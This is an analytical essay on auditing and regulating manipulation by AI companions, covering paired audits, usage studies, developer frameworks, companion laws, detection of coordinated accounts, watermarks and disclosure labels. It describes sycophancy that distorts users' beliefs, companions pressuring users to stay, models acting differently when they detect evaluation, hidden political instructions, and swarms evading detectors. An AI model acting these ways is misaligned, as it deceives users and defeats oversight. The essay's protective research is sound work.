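A false alarm can come from chance. At the usual 5% significance threshold, an auditor who checks an unbiased companion for bias towards 20 unrelated companies has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent bias (1 − 0.95²⁰). Repeating the suspicious comparison with fresh conversations would catch most of these errors, but not false alarms caused by a harmless difference between the copies. If the live companion can search the web and the clean copy can't, it may recommend the lender more often because the lender has cut its rates.

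A test can miss a hidden aim because it is too small or because the aim applies only to certain people. Suppose the hidden line raises recommendations from 10% to 60%, but only for the 2% of users who are deep in debt. The overall rate then rises from 10% to 11%, and even the test with 2,000 conversations would probably find nothing. A hundred conversations with each copy, all with users in debt, would expose the bias, but the auditor has to think to test that group. If the line takes effect only after three months of daily use, the auditor also has to simulate that use.

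### Measuring real conversations

Simulated users can't show how often things go wrong in practice. Measuring that requires real conversations, which usually only the developer has. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or hand over a decision that should reflect their own values. To protect privacy, the researchers worked mainly from summaries of similar conversations.

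The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 that carried this risk. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The risk of false beliefs came mostly from a model agreeing too readily with what users already believed, such as that relatives were spying on them. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risks got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is evidence from real use that training on approval can reward the wrong behaviour. But a few users who had sent messages written by the AI came back later to object that the words weren't really theirs.

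The ratings mostly measure the potential for harm. Signs that someone had adopted or acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, which is probably an underestimate because people don't always come back to report it. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues also judged each conversation alone, so a companion that shifted someone's views slightly every evening could pass every time. They did not look for hidden aims either, so they would probably have missed sensible-sounding advice that always favoured one lender.

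OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week and 0.03% of messages show signs of emotional reliance, meaning attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people.

Users who are too attached to an AI are hard to count because they are rare. Suppose 1,500 of every million users are too attached, and a classifier finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,200 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

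OpenAI also tested how ChatGPT replies to these users. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader judged 97% of replies from a new version of GPT-5 acceptable, up from 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new version than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across the sensitive subjects they rated, so the 97% score may reflect the grader's standards as much as the model's behavior.

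Tests can differ on what counts as a good reply. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good reply, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers talking to it that it can't replace people, then asks what makes talking to it easier. The question may help the user think, but the INTIMA benchmark could count it as an attempt to prolong the chat.

Researchers can learn more by linking people's chats to what they say about their lives. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes part of OpenAI's work with the MIT Media Lab, in which researchers ran emotion classifiers on about 3 million voice conversations from 6,000 heavy users over three months and surveyed 4,076 of those users. Unlike a benchmark or a week of unconnected transcripts, this method can follow the same person over time. It would still need a comparison group to show that the chatbot caused any change.

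### What developers commit to

Even good tests protect people only if companies act on the results. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tracks and what safeguards they require. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A gradual change in people's opinions hardly meets the last condition.

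OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating misuse, and relying on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. But the *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) says the models people use do not yet fully reflect it.

In May 2026, OpenAI returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. Manipulation is the only one without defined risk tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on who uses the model and whom they reach, but less convincing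 for clinging or guilt-tripping, which a test before release can find. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its overall approach.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April and still the latest version the company listed in July, keeps that threshold. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company assesses each new frontier model against the threshold before the model's first general release. If a model reaches it, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model.

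This is a firmer commitment than OpenAI's, but Google DeepMind also calls it exploratory, and the framework gives no number for "substantially". Google DeepMind treats manipulation as something outsiders might do with a model, and considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. Those measures might stop a rogue employee, but not an owner or chief executive who decided to use the model for manipulation.

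Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closest to the criteria used here. It tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. It suggests that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. When someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide that support while also caring that the person has other sources of it. Businesses that build on Claude may not use it against their own users.

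These are good aims, and Anthropic uses the constitution in training. But the constitution describes intended behaviour without setting a pass mark, so outsiders would need something like the paired test to know how closely Claude follows it. A large developer's document also doesn't bind a small company that builds a companion on a free, open model.

### After the audit

Even a thorough audit covers only the version it tested. OpenAI's score on emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97% between versions dated 15 August and 3 October 2025, so an audit of the first would have been badly out of date seven weeks later. That change was an improvement, but a new owner could make a system worse just as quickly. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment only if a later version is meaningfully more capable, so rewriting a companion's system prompt to favour a candidate wouldn't trigger a new one.

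Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In a September 2026 revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warned that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings, and gave the model's awareness of being evaluated as one reason for caution. An auditor's simulated users therefore have to look like real customers, which is harder with a companion because real customers have months of history with it.

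An auditor could maintain ordinary-looking accounts for months, with varied ages, politics and personal problems, and ask each companion the same questions every week. A sudden change in the answers would be a reason to ask the company what it had altered. The auditor wouldn't need access to private logs, but would miss manipulation aimed at a kind of user the accounts didn't imitate.

Auditors would probably need the chat logs to find that kind of bias. But giving the logs to outsiders would expose what users confide, which is what makes companions risky in the first place, as the dispute over Character.AI's chats showed. It might be safer for auditors to send their classifiers to the company and receive only counts, such as how often the companion recommended each lender to people in debt. The auditors would still have to trust that the company had run the classifiers on all the conversations.

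## Laws and platform defences

A test that exposes manipulation protects users only if someone can make the company stop. Governments have passed several laws on AI companions since 2025, but most deal with suicide, children, and whether people know they are talking to a machine. If a new owner secretly made an adult's companion favour a political party, the American companion laws would not prohibit it, and European law might not either. Platforms also have defences against false personas, but these are better at catching careless operators than skilled ones.

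The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Rule and status | Whom it protects | Main breaches | Enforcement | Reaches political influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | No suicide protocol; no AI notice where people could be misled | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | No |
| California SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | Under-18s | Clinging, flattery, romance, selling children's data | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child; harmed children can sue | No |
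| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Users of systems that meet a narrow definition | No suicide protocol; no regular AI notice | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | No |
| EU AI Act bans, in force since February 2025 | People in the EU | Harmful manipulation; exploiting certain vulnerabilities; reading emotions at work or school | National authorities and the EU's AI Office, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Possibly, if it causes significant harm |
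| EU AI Act disclosure duties, since August 2026 | People who talk to an AI | Not telling them it is an AI | The same bodies, with lower fines | Only by revealing the AI |
| EU AI Act election rules, from December 2027 | Voters | Offering a system meant to sway votes without the required safeguards | The same bodies | Yes, but they don't ban it |
| China's Measures, in force since July 2026 | Users in China, especially minors and the elderly | Causing dependence, manipulating decisions, blocking exit, content against the state | Several agencies, up to 200,000 yuan, or closure of the service | Yes, mostly to protect the state |
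| US Federal Trade Commission, existing powers | Consumers | Unfair or deceptive business practices | The commission | Only through commercial deception |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that people use only for work. ChatGPT therefore probably counts as a companion chatbot, although the Future of Privacy Forum, in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, expects uncertainty about general-purpose products.

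New York's definition is narrower. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) covers only systems that remember their users, ask unprompted questions about their emotions and keep up a dialogue about their personal lives. It also exempts systems that companies mainly design and market for efficiency, research or technical help. The makers of general chatbots could claim this exemption, even though most people who use AI for companionship use those chatbots.

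Both states require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. New York also requires a notice that the user isn't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and every three hours after that. California requires such a notice only if a reasonable person could be misled, or if the company knows the user is a minor. New York's definition mentions software that reads emotions in text, voices and faces, but the law doesn't limit how companies use the readings.

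California went much further to protect children in September 2026. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies will have to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from telling a child that it has feelings, discouraging breaks, or presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship. By default, the companion won't remember earlier conversations, and children will be limited to two hours of use a day. Companies also won't be allowed to sell what children tell a companion or use it to target advertising.

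Several of these provisions ban the kinds of pressure that make a companion manipulative. They will protect adults only if a company chooses to treat all users as children instead of working out their ages.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of its own rules don't start until 1 July. Unless another law fills the gap, California won't require break reminders for children during those six months.

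SB 1119 also requires independent child-safety audits every two years, starting by 2029. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, which probably covers most specialist companion companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) summarises a June version that would have required annual audits and given researchers access to anonymised audit data, but the enacted law does neither.

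### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation of adults as well as children. DLA Piper (2025) explains that the ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The distortion can be either the objective or the effect of the technique, so the ban may cover a companion that became manipulative through training without anyone planning it.

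A second ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation. Debt could qualify. Loneliness and grief are harder to fit into these categories, though they may be what a companion has the most information about. Mondaq gives the example of targeting poor areas with advertisements for predatory loans, which is illegal if the targeting is intentional, though ordinary advertising isn't manipulative in itself.

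The Act also bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, companies that read emotions from faces or voices must tell people that they are doing so. The Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't cover a companion that infers sadness from typed messages, the signal that most chatbots rely on.

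The bans took effect in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, delayed other parts of the Act. It also added a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material.

The start date for the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI remained 2 August 2026, as Cobalt confirms. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, so the marking duty has only just begun to apply to both new and existing systems.

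The Act's most explicit provision on politics classes AI systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" as high-risk. Companies may sell such systems, but must first assess and manage the risks. The amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* argues that the Act gives elections too little protection because hardly any application will fall into this category. An operator with a secret political aim is unlikely to describe its companion as a tool for influencing votes.

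### China

China's Interim Measures deal with emotional influence more directly than any of the Western laws. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they prohibit companies from pandering to users until the users become dependent, and from manipulating them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Companies may not aim to replace real social relationships or control users' psychology. When a user asks to leave, the companion must stop promptly and not try to prolong the conversation. This rule would outlaw the attempts to keep departing users talking that De Freitas and colleagues found on five popular apps.

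Companies can't give users' chats to third parties without explicit consent, and users can copy or delete their chats. A company must submit a safety assessment when it launches a service, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover topics such as how the company handles emergencies and protects minors, but the rules don't explicitly require a test for hidden aims.

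The same Measures forbid content that violates "socialist core values" or incites people against the state, and require training data to reflect those values. The Measures give users some protection from influence by companies but none from influence by the government.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares a draft of the Measures with the New York and California laws. Xin concludes that the American laws leave people to manage their own artificial relationships except in extreme cases such as suicide, while China regulates the relationships and the values built into them. This description fits New York's law well, but SB 1119 has since brought California's rules for children closer to China's approach.

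### Federal action and enforcement in the United States

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their AI companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, test for harm and protect children. The inquiry is a study and involves no accusation of wrongdoing, though it could lead to legal cases.

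Bills in Congress have also focused on children and physical harm. The GUARD Act, which senators from both parties introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. The AI LEAD Act would make it easier to sue over harm from AI products. Neither bill is aimed at political influence, and neither seems to have become law.

The federal government has tried to restrain state regulation. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. The order can't cancel a law by itself, and its proposed national standard exempts child-safety rules, so the companion laws may be relatively safe.

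There seems to be no public record of a penalty under SB 243, New York's companion law, the EU's manipulation ban or China's Measures. Authorities have so far relied on older laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check ages. Kentucky sued Character.AI under its consumer protection law in January 2026. That month, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over harm to children.

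State attorneys general may try to extend these older laws to cover manipulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter in which 42 attorneys general told AI developers that sycophantic outputs are "dark patterns". No court seems to have ruled on that argument.

### A companion with a new, partisan owner

Suppose an investor buys a popular companion, much as Smirks and Pangs is buying Character.AI's platform. The new owner adds an instruction to the system prompt to favour one party whenever politics comes up. The companion then uses true but one-sided arguments and doesn't mention the instruction. The owner keeps the suicide protocol and the notices that the companion is an AI.

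The owner would be complying with both SB 243 and New York's law. New York's definition of an operator includes a company's beneficial owners, so the attorney general could pursue the investor behind the purchase, but only over a missing notice or protocol. From July 2027, SB 1119 would restrict the sale of children's chats, but it doesn't treat political persuasion as a harm.

An older California law, in force since 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to influence someone's vote while deceiving them about whether it is a bot. The companion's users know it is an AI, so its owner wouldn't be breaking that law either.

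The FTC might have a case if the owner falsely advertised the companion as neutral, or broke a promise about how it would use people's chats. Otherwise, the owner would probably argue that the First Amendment protects a companion's political slant as it protects a newspaper's. Courts haven't settled how far that protection extends to a chatbot's replies.

In the EU, authorities would have to show that the companion used a manipulative or deceptive technique and that significant harm was likely. Concealing the instruction might count as deception, but it isn't clear that a changed vote is significant harm to the voter or anyone else. The European Partnership for Democracy complains that the Commission's guidelines on the bans contain no concrete election examples, so neither the owner nor the regulator could be sure whether the bans apply.

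The EU's separate regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, may fit better. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsors, and it can cover messages designed to influence an election as well as messages for a party. If the companion's replies count as advertising, its owner would have to reveal the sponsor. The owner would also need a legal basis to use what people had confided about their politics, since EU data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive.

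In China, a companion that promoted an opposition movement would break the Measures, but one that praised the Communist Party would not.

Even where a law applies, someone has to discover the instruction before it can be enforced. None of these laws requires a company to tell adults that their companion has a new owner with a new political aim, or to let outsiders compare the companion's answers before and after a sale.

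### Detecting coordinated accounts

False personas leave different evidence from a slanted companion, because platforms can compare many accounts and look for coordination that would be unlikely among independent people. For example, the accounts may repeatedly share the same links within seconds of each other.

To detect coordinated accounts, platforms need to combine several signals, such as timing, wording and login details, because timing alone would flag many innocent accounts. If two accounts each post in 100 of a week's roughly 10,000 minutes, chosen independently, they will post in the same minute about once. The chance that they share ten or more minutes is about one in 19 million. But a platform with a million such accounts has about 500 billion pairs to compare, so roughly 26,000 innocent pairs would still share that many. Real people also post during the same football match or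 protest, which produces many more coincidences.

An AI swarm could make itself harder to detect by varying the timing and wording of its posts. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They found it because some accounts had posted ChatGPT's refusals by mistake. The AI-text detectors they tried couldn't reliably distinguish the network from real people. The University of Zurich's AI accounts also went unnoticed on Reddit, though they didn't act together.

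Simple facts about an account can help more than an analysis of its writing. In November 2025, X began showing the country where an account is based, and users quickly found popular accounts that posed as American patriots but apparently operated from abroad. But some locations were wrong, and showing an account's country can endanger a user who lives there and criticises its government.

Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory that would share evidence of such campaigns between platforms and researchers. This makes sense because a persona might befriend someone on one service and recruit them on another, so no single company would see the whole operation. The observatory would need access to data, privacy protections, and enough independence that governments couldn't use it against their critics. It might also be fragile. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which did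 similar work, shrank drastically in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional investigations.

### Provenance and proof of personhood

Provenance methods record where a piece of content came from. One type attaches a signed record to an image or video, and platforms can check that record. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice where few would look.

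Text can carry a hidden statistical mark instead. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in 2023, a secret key marks about half of the possible next words as "green" at each step, and the model slightly prefers them. If a text has *n* words and *g* are green, the detector calculates

*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2)

Suppose 70% of the words in marked text are green. A 400-word essay then has a *z* of 8, which unmarked text would almost never reach by chance. A 25-word comment has a *z* of only 2, which unmarked text would reach about 2% of the time. On a platform with millions of short comments, this would cause many false accusations. Rewriting the text weakens the mark, and someone running an open model can leave it out. The EU's marking duty should therefore help more with images and long texts than with a swarm's short replies.

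Identity checks limit how many accounts one person can run. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" in 2024. A trusted body, such as a government, would check that someone is a real person and issue them one credential. The person could use cryptography to prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. Each website would see a different pseudonym for that person, so it could limit people to one account without learning their names or tracking them across other sites.

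If each persona needed a different person's credentials, a swarm of ten thousand would be much more expensive to run. But people could sell or rent their credentials, or let an AI post for them. The evidence on synthetic consensus also suggests that an operator may need only a handful of personas in one community. People without documents could also lose access.

South Korea's experience shows the risks of a cruder system. From 2007 it required users of large websites to verify their identities before posting. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular services. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the requirement in 2012, finding that it restricted speech without clear evidence of a public benefit. Personhood credentials would avoid storing names on every website, but people who need anonymity would still have to trust the issuer.

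None of these measures would expose the partisan companion, because it is openly an AI, uses a single account, and could put every required mark on its output.

### Do labels reduce persuasion?

Most companion laws require disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, but this does very little to protect people from persuasion. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They randomly told participants that the author was an AI, told them it was a human expert, or gave no information about authorship. The messages moved people's views by nearly 10 points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved.

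Labelling advertisements didn't work much better in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Labels can also backfire if platforms apply them unevenly. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that attaching warnings to some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. An unlabelled AI persona might similarly seem more human on a platform that labels most AI accounts.

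Disclosure can reduce persuasion, as the warning in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* did. But telling users that a companion is an AI seems to have much less effect than warning them about what it is trying to do. Companion laws mostly require only the label identifying it as an AI, which still makes fraud harder when a victim would otherwise believe they were confiding in a person.

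A duty to disclose political and paid aims would also not require officials to decide which opinions are too biased. But a dishonest operator would ignore the duty, so it needs to be backed by tests like the paired comparison.

### Protecting support that people value

Many people find comfort in AI companions, and a badly designed rule could take that away. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, AB 1064, because he thought its restrictions might amount to a ban on minors' use of conversational AI. Character.AI closed open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators. This protected some children from danger, but others lost something they relied on, as adults did when Replika changed.

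Reminders that a companion isn't human could also harm users. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that most users already know this, and that repeating it to someone isolated and distressed could make them feel worse. They present this as a concern, not an experimental result, but regulators should test it before requiring more frequent reminders.

This objection is strongest against rules that restrict warmth itself. SB 1119 requires companies to try to stop companions from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. A cautious company might respond by making its companion change the subject whenever a child is upset. Bans on companions for minors go further.

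The objection is much weaker against rules on pressuring users to stay, selling their chats or hiding a sponsor. Flourish seems to help its users without pressuring them to stay. Users don't lose a companion because it lets them end a conversation, or because a new owner must ask before taking over their private chats.
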